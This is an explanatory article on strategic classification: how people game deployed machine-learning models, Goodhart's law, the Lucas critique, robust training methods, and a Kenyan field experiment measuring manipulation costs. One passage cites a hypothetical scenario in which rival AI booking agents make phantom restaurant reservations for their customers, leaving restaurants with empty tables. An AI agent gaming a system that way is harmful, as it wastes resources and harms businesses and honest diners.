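# Designing machine learning deployments for the people who will respond to them

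## How people respond to a deployed model

Banks, schools, employers and online shops use machine learning models to decide whom to accept, what to charge and what to show. Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and uses them to predict the outcomes of new cases. A model's features are the recorded facts about each person, product or message that it takes as input. A bank's model might use income, number of credit cards and years at the current address. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the model and bears the consequences of its errors.

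Supervised learning assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. A lender's past applicants filled in their forms without knowing which answers a future model would reward. But once a model's output affects whether people get a loan, admission or a job, they have a reason to change the features it uses. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on this problem, gives everyday examples, such as opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, retaking standardised tests, and switching schools to improve class rank.

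*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example. The number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of how well the child does at school, so a model trained on past pupils would give the book count some weight in admissions. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the count matters can buy many that nobody reads, without their children doing any better at school. The pattern in the old data was real, but it held because parents did not yet have a reason to buy books to influence admissions.

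Buying the books is gaming because it changes a feature without changing the quality the school wants to judge. Some responses are instead what researchers call improvement. As Podimata points out, a student who studies harder to clear an admission threshold also changes the features, but becomes a better candidate by doing so.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s, when governments based policy on statistical relationships found in past data. In 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money British households and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank cited it as one reason to lift direct limits on bank lending, arguing that interest rates alone could control the money supply. After the limits ended in 1971, banks began to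 compete for deposits by offering much better rates, the money supply grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the banks' new behaviour. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the equation for the measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch almost always failed worst.

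Goodhart made the observation half-jokingly in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a bibliography of its published research, the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies that paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

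In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why such collapses should be expected. An economic model fitted to past data summarises people's decisions about spending, investing and working, which made sense under the policies of the time. When policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, so the fitted model no longer describes the economy. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

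Lucas gives an example involving inflation and output. A producer who sees the price of its goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. In data from a period of steady average inflation, unexpected price rises therefore coincide with higher output, and an economist will find what looks like a dependable trade-off. A government that tries to exploit the trade-off by keeping inflation permanently higher gains no extra output, because producers come to expect the higher rate and stop mistaking it for higher demand.

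Lucas accepted that the econometric models he criticised forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this success provided no evidence about what a new policy would do. A deployer is in the same position before launch. High accuracy on last year's applicants is evidence about how people behaved when no model was judging them, and launching the model changes the policy. Lucas also argued that people's responses become predictable when they know the rule and the rule stays fixed, because an analyst can then estimate how behaviour varies with it.

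### Best response and its cost

Goodhart's law alone gives a deployer no means of working out which features will fail, or how badly. That depends on what people stand to gain and what a change would cost them. Most research on the subject assumes that each person picks the features that maximise value minus cost:

x̂ = argmax over x′ of [ value(x′; f) − cost(x, x′) ]

Here f is the model, x stands for the person's original features, and x′ for any others the person could present instead. "Argmax" means the option with the highest total, so x̂ is the choice that leaves the person best off, called their best response to the model. The second term is the manipulation cost, which is the money, time or risk it takes to get from x to x′.

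Hardt and colleagues assume that moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. Suppose that a school accepts children from homes with at least 100 books, that a second-hand book costs £2, and that every family values a place at £1,000. A family with 50 books spends £100 and gains £900 overall. It stops at 100 because another book would add cost but no value. A family with 10 books spends £180 and also gains. Every applicant now meets the threshold, so the count no longer distinguishes between them. If books cost £30 each, a family with 80 would still spend £600 to qualify, but a family with 50 would not buy any, because the missing books would cost £1,500, more than the place is worth to it. The count would then still give the school some information about how many books families had originally.

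Deploying a model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to its move first and the other side sees it and responds. The deployer moves first by putting the model to use, and the people it is used to judge move second. A deployer who can work out their best response in advance can choose the model with that response in mind. This is the starting point of strategic classification, a branch of machine learning named after the paper by Hardt and colleagues.

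The formula only roughly describes how real people behave. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rule used to judge them, and that some can change their features more easily than others. A family with spare money can buy more books than a family without it, whatever their children's abilities. The formula is most useful for finding features that are easy to change and that people benefit from changing.

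### Users, buyers and adversaries

The people who respond to a model want different things from it. Some users, such as applicants for a loan or a job, want a better outcome for themselves. Buyers want a better price or product. Adversaries, such as spammers and fraudsters, want to profit at the deployer's expense. Other users have incentives that align with the deployer's, because both want the model's output to be right.

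*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) shows that one formula can cover much of this variety by changing only the value term. A loan applicant gains from a favourable output whether or not it is correct, an adversary gains from an incorrect one, and someone looking for a film to watch gains from a correct one. It also distinguishes predictions about people, as in lending and hiring, from predictions for people, as in search and recommendation. The formula can also cover a buyer if value is measured as money saved, although the saving may come only on a later purchase.

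A defence that suits one of these groups can fail with another, or do damage. For example, deployers often say they keep a model secret to prevent gaming, notably in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues object that details leak and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

A further difficulty is that job applicants respond to a secret rule by guessing what it is. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, comparing people who expected an AI to assess them with those who expected a human. Participants tended to assume that an AI favors analytical thinking, so they presented themselves as more analytical. In one study they rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when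 they expected an AI. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment.

The job was imaginary and the pass mark was an illustration, so the 27% can't be taken as an estimate for any real employer. But the shift appeared across several designs, including one in which a real algorithm decided who entered a paid research pool. It disappeared when the researchers first asked participants to write down why their beliefs about the algorithm might be wrong. An employer might therefore get more honest answers by correcting applicants' guesses than by staying silent, though fully explaining the criteria would also help applicants tailor their answers to them.

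Buyers may be able to game a system without knowing its rule. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 on which rival AI booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their customers. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. If holding a table costs nothing, an agent can hold several without understanding the restaurant's software, so hiding that software would not help. Requiring a deposit would help, but it would also put off some honest diners.

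When designing a model that adversaries will try to evade, it helps to identify what they can't give up without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but if the message exists to spread a link to malicious software, removing the link makes it useless to the spammer. A filter that relies on such links keeps much of its effectiveness even when spammers know what it looks for.

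Applicants and the institution using a model can want the same outcome. Some early research on adversaries used zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Hardt and colleagues reject that assumption for their own problem, because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides. Qualified people also have reason to adapt if they expect the model to reject them by mistake. A college that treated every change in an application as an attack would turn away some of the students it wants.

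Secrecy does harm when the incentives of deployer and users align, and Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that the deployer should then explain its model clearly, so that users can make the changes that help it most. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much such changes can help. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts, or text instructions, for an image generator. The 1,893 participants in the final sample each made at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the closest results. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3.

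As expected, the DALL-E 3 group came closer to the target. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. The change of model alone accounted for 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model. A third group used DALL-E 3 while a language model rewrote their prompts without telling them, a default feature meant to improve the pictures. This removed 58% of the gain. The percentages will not carry over to other products, because the study tested old image models on a single task. Still, the rewriting acted roughly like a defence against gaming by coming between the user's chosen input and the model, and in this case the users' choices had been improving the results.

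### Data that drift for other reasons

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence outcomes, gives population ageing as an example. Researchers call this kind of drift exogenous, and they call drift caused by the model's use endogenous. Lucas likewise noted that some of the drift in economic models came from new technology rather than from people's responses to policy.

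Retraining can correct for changes that would have happened without the model, but it can set off further changes when people are responding to the model. Suppose a school's admissions model uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict school results. If book counts become less predictive because families now read on screens, the school can retrain on recent pupils and carry on. If they become less predictive because parents are filling attics with books to get their children admitted, retraining moves the weight to some other feature, perhaps music lessons, and parents start paying for music lessons.

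Most deployers will face changes in the data that their model causes and changes that would happen anyway. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the data at any moment as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that changes independently of it. They find that retraining on the latest data works when the shifts are mild and does poorly when they are unpredictable.

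The causes are hard to tell apart using only the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) compares several statistical measures of drift and finds that none is sufficient on its own. For instance, a measure based only on the inputs misses a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Falling accuracy mixes several effects, and two episodes of drift with similar statistics can need quite different remedies. If a school's book counts stop being predictive, the school would learn more from asking a few families when they bought the books than from the statistics.

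## Training a classifier that expects to be gamed

Hardt and colleagues set out strategic classification as a game with exact rules, and most later research starts from their version.

### The rules of the game

The players are a deployer and a population of applicants. Each applicant has features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 for a qualified applicant and −1 for an unqualified one. Changing features from x to y costs c(x, y). The game then runs as follows:

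1. The deployer knows the cost function and sees a sample of past applicants, with their honest features and true labels.
2. It publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for any set of features.
3. Each applicant, knowing f and the costs, presents the features Δ(x) that maximise f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).
4. The deployer's payoff is the share of applicants it gets right, meaning those for whom f(Δ(x)) = h(x).

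The last step compares the decision on the new features with the applicant's original label. The game therefore treats every change as gaming, even if the applicant has really improved.

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected applicant will change their features if doing so gets them accepted and costs less than 2. Applicants who would be accepted anyway change nothing, and neither do those for whom every change that would get them accepted costs 2 or more. The value 2 reflects only the choice of units.

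Hardt and colleagues judge a learning method against the "strategic maximum", the highest accuracy a deployer could achieve if they knew everyone's true label in advance. This maximum can be well below 100%. If an unqualified applicant can acquire, with acceptable effort, every set of features that a qualified one can, no classifier can accept the qualified applicant and reject the unqualified one.

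### A worked example with one score

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score by d subtracts 4d. Nobody will raise a score by more than 0.25, because that would subtract more than acceptance adds.

A deployer who ignores gaming will set the threshold at 0.5, which makes no mistakes on past data. After launch, everyone who started between 0.25 and 0.5 moves up to the threshold and gets in, so the deployer wrongly accepts 25% of all applicants.

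With a threshold of 0.75, getting in is worth the cost only for people who started at 0.5 or above, so the deployer accepts exactly the qualified. But those who started between 0.5 and 0.75 must raise their scores by 0.125 on average, at an average cost of 0.5, to prove they are qualified, which their original scores already showed. The total cost is the same under both thresholds, since either way a quarter of applicants bear an average cost of 0.5, but it falls on the unqualified under the lower threshold and on the qualified under the higher one. If raising a score costs some groups more than others, the burden will also be unequal.

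The higher threshold works only if the deployer has the costs right:

| True cost of raising a score by d | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 50% wrongly accepted | 25% wrongly accepted |
| 4d | 25% wrongly accepted | No mistakes |
| 8d | 12.5% wrongly accepted | 12.5% wrongly rejected |
| Too high for anyone to bother | No mistakes | 25% wrongly rejected |

In this example, preparing for gaming that never happens does as much damage as ignoring real gaming. The higher threshold also works only if qualified people know they have to respond. If half of those between 0.5 and 0.75 never hear about the threshold, the deployer wrongly rejects 12.5% of applicants. Podimata describes 2021 work by Jagadeesan and colleagues that found this kind of brittleness in standard methods and proposed assuming that people respond to a slightly blurred version of the rule.

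### Why some costs make learning easy

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient learning method for costs they call separable, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The simplest case uses the same function g for both terms, so the cost of moving from x to y is g(y) − g(x), or zero if that difference is negative. Buying books and the score example both have this form, and in the score example g is four times the score. The definition also requires that everyone have at least one option with zero cost, and staying at x is normally such an option.

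Costs are separable when the cost of changing features splits into one part that depends only on a person's original features and another that depends only on their new ones. Everyone who wants to be accepted then aims for the accepted features that minimize the second part, wherever they start. That minimum alone determines who gets in, however complicated the published rule is. The deployer can therefore replace any rule with a simple threshold on the second part and accept exactly the same people.

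Finding a good rule reduces to finding one threshold. The algorithm takes the price of each past applicant's features and works out the highest price the applicant could reach, which is at most 2 more. It tries each of these as the threshold and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. A sample of 1,000 applicants gives at most 1,001 thresholds, including one that rejects everybody. Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough data the result comes as close as the deployer likes to the strategic maximum. This holds even if the true rule h is so intricate that no ordinary algorithm could learn it efficiently, because gaming blurs the fine detail that makes such rules hard to learn.

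Separability is a strong assumption when there are several features. It implies that a family can sell £100 worth of books, spend the money on music lessons and be no worse off. The algorithm then ranks applicants by the total price of what they present, and uses the training labels, which record who was qualified, only to set the threshold. If expensive features are poor evidence of quality, even the best available rule will perform badly.

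Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard for general cost functions. Computer scientists know of no fast method for NP-hard problems, and most doubt that one exists. The problem is hard because each set of features the deployer accepts attracts everyone who can reach it at a low enough cost, qualified or not. If different people can reach different sets, the deployer has to compare combinations of sets to accept, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The proof translates 3SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a population of applicants in which the deployer can do better than rejecting everyone only if the logic problem has a solution. The result holds even if the deployer knows every label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. But it concerns the worst case, and approximate methods may still do well on real data.

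Some cost functions fall between these extremes. Each person has k routes, each with a separable cost, and takes the one with the lowest cost. The algorithm extends to these functions, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

Gaming can also affect whether any amount of data is enough. Learning theorists measure the richness of a set of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. A deployer can learn a good rule from a limited sample if the VC dimension is finite, but has no such guarantee if it is infinite. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a set of rules for classifying cases described by a single number. Its VC dimension is 1, so it is very easy to learn. Each rule accepts isolated points that no other rule accepts, so one accepted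 case identifies the rule. Once people can move a fixed distance in either direction, however short, neighbouring points become interchangeable, an accepted case no longer identifies the rule, and the VC dimension becomes infinite.

Practitioners are unlikely to meet such rules. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible whenever both the rules and the possible moves can be defined using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear models, decision trees and common neural networks with the usual measures of distance. For deployers who use these, the harder problems are computation and finding out the true costs.

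### The review-spam test

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, half of them spam. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and set the costs by hand, based on how much revenue a spammer would lose by making each change. They assigned high costs to removing a link or phone number and to gaining followers, and a tenth as much to adding words or capital letters. They describe the exact values as rather arbitrary.

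The researchers compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. To allow for errors in the cost estimates, they trained their algorithm on one set of costs and simulated spammers who faced another. The simulated costs had different weights and an extra term that grew with the square of the distance moved. In their graphs, the algorithm beat the standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates were far off. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's output as an additional costly feature was even more accurate across a wide range of settings.

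Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, reran the test and reported figures. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier, no gaming | 81% |
| Standard classifier, with gaming | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, squared term near zero | about 69% |
| The same algorithm as the squared term grows | falls quickly to 50% |
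| Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, squared term weighted 0.2 or more | about 80% |

The rerun casts doubt on the original finding that the algorithm tolerates errors in the costs, since a modest squared term made it useless. The comparison also favors Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, because they trained it on the exact costs the simulated spammers faced. Neither version tested how real spammers respond to a classifier. The 80% is best read as what a deployer could recover if it knew the costs perfectly and spammers followed the formula.

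### Putting the response inside the loss

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a total penalty for mistakes on past cases. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, strategic empirical risk minimisation, calculates the penalty on the features people would present in response to the model:

minimise over f: Σ L( f(Δ_f(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and true label of past case i, L is the penalty, and Δ_f(xᵢ) is that person's best response to f. The model appears twice because people change their features in response to it, and it then classifies the changed features. Each training step computes everyone's response to the current model, measures the mistakes, and adjusts the model, accounting for how the responses will also change.

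The program needs the slope of the loss to know which way to adjust, but the best response gives no useful slope. In the earlier example, an applicant with a score of 0.4 will raise it to meet a threshold of 0.64 and get in. If the threshold is 0.66, reaching it takes more than acceptance is worth, so the applicant stays at 0.4. The applicant's decision changes only at 0.65, and small changes to the threshold anywhere else don't affect it.

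Levanon and Rosenfeld avoid this problem by replacing the accept-or-reject decision with a smooth S-shaped curve when they calculate applicants' responses. Simulated applicants then gain something from nearly passing, and their responses change gradually as the model changes. The method also works with nonlinear models. On financial records of companies at risk of bankruptcy, where only the latest figures could be manipulated, a neural network trained this way beat one trained normally by roughly 15 percentage points.

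Podimata objects that the real problem often isn't smooth, since a loan applicant gains nothing from nearly qualifying. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) shows with a small example what can go wrong. The example uses hinge loss, a standard penalty that is convex when people don't respond. A convex loss has a bowl-shaped graph, so following the slope downhill leads to the best model. When one person can move by up to 0.1, the loss is no longer convex. Two classifiers have losses of 0.99 and 0.875, and the classifier halfway between them has a loss of 0.95, which is higher than their average of about 0.93. That is impossible for a convex loss. Without convexity, training can settle on a poor model.

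Linear models can be trained without calculating each person's response. In their 2022 paper on aligned incentives, Levanon and Rosenfeld propose a "strategic hinge" loss whose penalty accounts for how far people can move. Neural networks have no equivalent shortcut, so training them depends more on how well responses are predicted.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) measures the error in a common approximation, which assumes that people try to raise the model's raw score when they really want to pass. As a result, some simulated applicants change more than they need to, and others who could pass don't try. Geary and colleagues instead search for the change that gets a person accepted with the least effort, and discard it if the effort outweighs the value of acceptance. On a consumer credit dataset, their method found that 21% of cases could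 game a neural network, compared with 5% using the approximation. Both figures count only changes that succeed and are worth making, so the higher one must be nearer the truth. Their method found more gaming in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The same experiments show that training on a bad prediction of gaming can be worse than ignoring gaming. On six of nine datasets, neural networks trained against the approximation did worse under simulated gaming than networks trained normally. On data about bank customers, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 81% for normal training. Geary and colleagues' full method reached 85.5% on the same data and beat normal training on seven of the nine datasets. Its gains were always less than five percentage points, and some were within the margin of error.

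Levanon and Rosenfeld found something similar with artificial data in which people could move only along a curve. A model trained on the assumption that they could move freely scored 52%, and one that ignored gaming scored 89%. A model that first learned the shape of the curve scored 98%. A deployer who knows little about how people will respond may therefore do better to start with an ordinary model and watch how they respond to it.

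### When the deployer does not know the costs

A deployer who doesn't know the costs can prepare for the worst case within a plausible range. Suppose that in the score example the deployer knows only that raising a score by d costs between 2d and 8d. A threshold of about 0.81 is then the safest choice, because at most 19% of its decisions can be wrong, compared with 25% for a threshold of 0.75. In support of this approach, Podimata reports a 2024 result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that a deployer who trains on a single cost estimate gets no useful guarantee unless the estimate is exactly right. In a test by Levanon and Rosenfeld on artificial data, the true costs were a quarter of the deployer's estimate. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy, and training for the worst case in a range around it gave 91%.

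The range may shift because a deployer's decisions can affect the cost of gaming. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops the usual assumption that costs are fixed, and cites evidence that lax oversight lowers the cost of manipulation. In the score example, a year of lenient decisions might encourage a coaching industry that halves the cost of raising a score. A threshold of 0.75 would then admit everyone who starts at 0.25 or above.

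Sometimes the deployer can choose how hard it is for people to change a feature. A bank that uses the number of credit cards as a feature may also issue cards, and can make them harder to get. In another of Levanon and Rosenfeld's artificial tests, choosing the model together with how hard the features were to change raised accuracy from 72% to 97%.

The other approach is to learn from people's responses as they come in. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a deployer who publishes a new classifier in each round. One person then presents features, and the deployer later learns that person's true label. The deployer never sees the person's original features or the costs of changing them, both of which can differ from person to person. In this model, only unqualified people game the classifier, as with a spam filter where honest senders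 write normally.

Researchers judge such a deployer by its regret, which is how much more it lost than it would have by using the best single classifier, chosen in hindsight, in every round. There are two ways to work out what another classifier would have lost. In the formulas below, f_t is the classifier used in round t, x̂_t(f) is what that round's person would present in response to f, and ℓ is the loss.

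External regret = Σ ℓ(f_t, x̂_t(f_t)) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, x̂_t(f_t))

Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ(f_t, x̂_t(f_t)) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, x̂_t(f))

External regret, the ordinary kind, evaluates an alternative classifier on the features people presented in response to the classifier actually deployed. Stackelberg regret evaluates it on the features they would have presented if the deployer had used the alternative.

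The score example shows the difference. After a deployer launches the 0.75 threshold, its records contain no scores between 0.5 and 0.75, because everyone who started in that range has raised their score to 0.75. On those records, a threshold of 0.55 looks just as accurate as 0.75. If the deployer switched to 0.55, everyone who started at 0.3 or above would get in, and 20% of applicants would be wrongly accepted.

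Chen and colleagues prove that the two kinds of regret can conflict completely. Their example has two classifiers, here called A and B, and four kinds of people who can each move by up to 0.1. The expected error rates are:

| | When people respond to A | When people respond to B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 20% | 90% |
| Judged by B | 5% | 25% |

A deployer using A makes mistakes on 20% of people. Judging by its records, B would make mistakes on only 5%, so it switches. People then respond to B, and the error rate rises to 25%. Judging by the new records, A would make mistakes on 90%, so the deployer stays with B. Its external regret per round shrinks towards zero, but it keeps making five more mistakes per hundred people than it would with A. If it had stayed with A, the better choice, its external regret would have kept growing by 15 mistakes per hundred people. In this example, no sequence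 of choices keeps both external regret and avoidable mistakes low.

Many standard online learning algorithms guarantee only low external regret, so they offer no protection against this problem. Neither does the common practice of testing a new model on logged data before launch. A live trial can reveal the problem if people know about the new model and have time to respond.

A deployer can achieve low Stackelberg regret, but it takes many rounds. Dong and colleagues do this by making the loss convex again, which requires assuming that people care about their raw score, not just about passing, and that their costs rise more than proportionally with how far they change their features. If costs rose only in proportion, anyone who found a change worthwhile would want to keep going forever. Under these assumptions, regret over n rounds grows roughly as n^(3/4) when a fixed share of people game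 the classifier, compared with √n when nobody does. Leaving constants aside, the average excess loss per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 with gaming and 0.01 without. The deployer learns less from people who game because it sees only how they responded to the classifier it used, so it has to try random variations to find out which changes reduce its loss.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, accounts for people who care only about passing. If the deployer knows that nobody can move further than δ, each set of presented features narrows down where that person started. The deployer can then work out what would have happened under any classifier whose boundary is far enough away, without trying it. Grinder's regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm could guarantee, but its running time grows as the number of rounds raised to the power of the number of features. With 1,000 rounds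 and the 15 features of the spam test, it would need about 10⁴⁵ steps. Chen and colleagues present it as showing what is possible in principle.

An online learner can make far fewer mistakes when the deployer knows which changes people can make. Podimata describes a method for cases where one candidate rule is perfect. Its mistakes grow with the number of changes open to each person times the logarithm of the number of candidates. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, without that knowledge, mistakes must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate rules and five possible changes per person, this means roughly 35 mistakes with the knowledge and 1,000 without it, again ignoring constants.

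## Measuring how people respond, and what disclosure costs

To train a model that accounts for how people will respond to it, a deployer has to know what it costs them to change each feature. Hardt and colleagues set those costs by hand for their spam test, and most later studies also simulated people's responses. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the costs in a field experiment in Kenya. They used the measurements to train a rule, then paid people according to it. They know of no earlier study that tested such a rule on people who were actually gaming it.

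### An app that imitated a digital lender

Digital lenders in Kenya use machine learning to compute credit scores from data on applicants' phones. Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Borrowers who learn which habits raise their score can borrow more. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

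Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that paid people according to how they used their phones, and recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, covering calls, texts, battery use and other apps. Each week it offered a "challenge" that explained how the payment would be decided. The average payment was about $4, close to the typical digital loan of $4.80. Borrowers have to repay a loan, so a payment of the same size probably gives people a stronger reason to game the system.

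The researchers assigned the challenges at random. In control weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. A simple challenge paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A complex challenge worked more like a lender's model, offering up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from someone's phone use that they had a trait such as high income or intelligence.

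### What each behaviour costs to change

Björkegren and colleagues assume a linear rule, which pays α + β′x to a person with features x. The weights β set the payment for each unit of each behaviour, and α is a fixed amount. They also assume that the cost of changing behaviour is quadratic:

cost = ½ (x − x₀)′ C (x − x₀)

Here x₀ is the person's natural behaviour, and the matrix C describes how hard each behaviour is to change. With quadratic costs, each further step away from natural behaviour costs more than the last. People therefore keep going until the next step would cost as much as it pays, which gives the best response:

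x* = x₀ + C⁻¹β

For a single behaviour with weight β and cost c, people change the behaviour by β divided by c. If a rule pays 2 cents per call and c is 0.5, people make four extra calls.

The researchers could estimate c from the simple challenges because they set the payments at random, so people offered more were otherwise similar to people offered less. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5 a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The individual estimates are noisy (the standard error for texts is 16), but a joint test across behaviours left little doubt that people were responding to the payments.

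The final estimates were plausible. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. The estimated cost was 0.03 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made and 1.11 for a call received. Average call length barely changed. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The data gave some support to the assumption of quadratic costs. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula predicts, though people responded less to deductions than to rewards. The researchers also assumed that paying for one behaviour leaves the others unchanged, but paying for missed incoming calls raised the number of texts sent, perhaps because people texted friends to ask them to ring. The estimates of most such effects were too imprecise to use.

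Few deployers can run an experiment like this before launch, so the researchers also asked people to guess the results. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the July 2023 version of the paper, describes a survey in which 171 people, including academics, Busara staff and American crowd workers, predicted how Kenyans would react to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs.

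The survey greatly understated how much the costs differ. In an online appendix dated August 2026 on the American Economic Association's website, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the measured and guessed costs for seven features used in their rules. The measured costs differ by a factor of about 100, and the guessed costs by less than a factor of two. Even so, in a simulation of a disclosed rule for income, the guesses gave about four-fifths as much improvement as the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference. A survey is therefore a reasonable starting point where an experiment is impossible, though two simulated outcomes are weak evidence.

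### Fitting a rule to the world it creates

The strategy-robust estimator does for regression what Levanon and Rosenfeld's method does for classification. It chooses the weights that best fit the behaviour people will show once the rule is in use:

minimise over α and β: Σ [ yᵢ − α − β′( x₀ᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β ) ]²

Here yᵢ is the payment person i should receive given their true characteristics, and the expression in round brackets is that person's best response. The deployer does not know how good each person is at gaming, so the program averages over many random draws of Cᵢ. The researchers also limited each rule to three features, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen.

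The standard method in the experiment was LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights. The penalty makes the fit to past data slightly worse in order to improve predictions about new people who behave in the same way. The robust estimator also fits past data less well, but its purpose is to better predict the behaviour of people who have seen the rule and reacted to it, which Björkegren and colleagues call counterfactual fit.

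In one simulation, designed so that gaming would matter a great deal, an ordinary regression's squared error rose from 0.25 on the training data to about 4,200 after people responded. The robust rule's error fell from 7.3 to 6.9.

Gaming does little harm to accuracy if everyone does it equally. Suppose a rule pays for texts, and everyone sends ten more than usual. The deployer can lower the fixed amount α by the value of ten texts, and the rule is as accurate as before, although people have wasted their effort. But if some people send five extra and others fifteen, a gap of ten texts between two people may reflect only skill at gaming. The estimator therefore cuts the weight on behaviours where gaming varies most between people. In Kenya, these behaviours were also the easiest to change on average.

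The two rules for identifying high earners show the adjustment. Weights are in US cents per action:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Weight in standard rule | Weight in robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the control data, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard rule deducts 0.395 cents for each text sent, so the formula predicts that an average person will send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 divided by 0.035). The same calculation predicts only 1.3 extra calls. The robust rule cuts the deduction for texts by almost three quarters and keeps most of the weight on calls.

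Deployers could instead leave out every feature that is easy to change. The 2023 version tests this in simulations and finds that it can make predictions worse by discarding too much useful information. A text count may still be informative even if some people inflate it, and a small weight lets the rule use it without giving people much reason to fake it.

### How much accuracy disclosure cost

In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Participants who weren't shown the rule knew only the goal, such as looking like a high earner. Those who were shown it also saw the formula in everyday language and had a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn them.

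The table shows the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics tested. The error is the difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Switching to the robust rule therefore removed more than half of the increase in error caused by disclosure.

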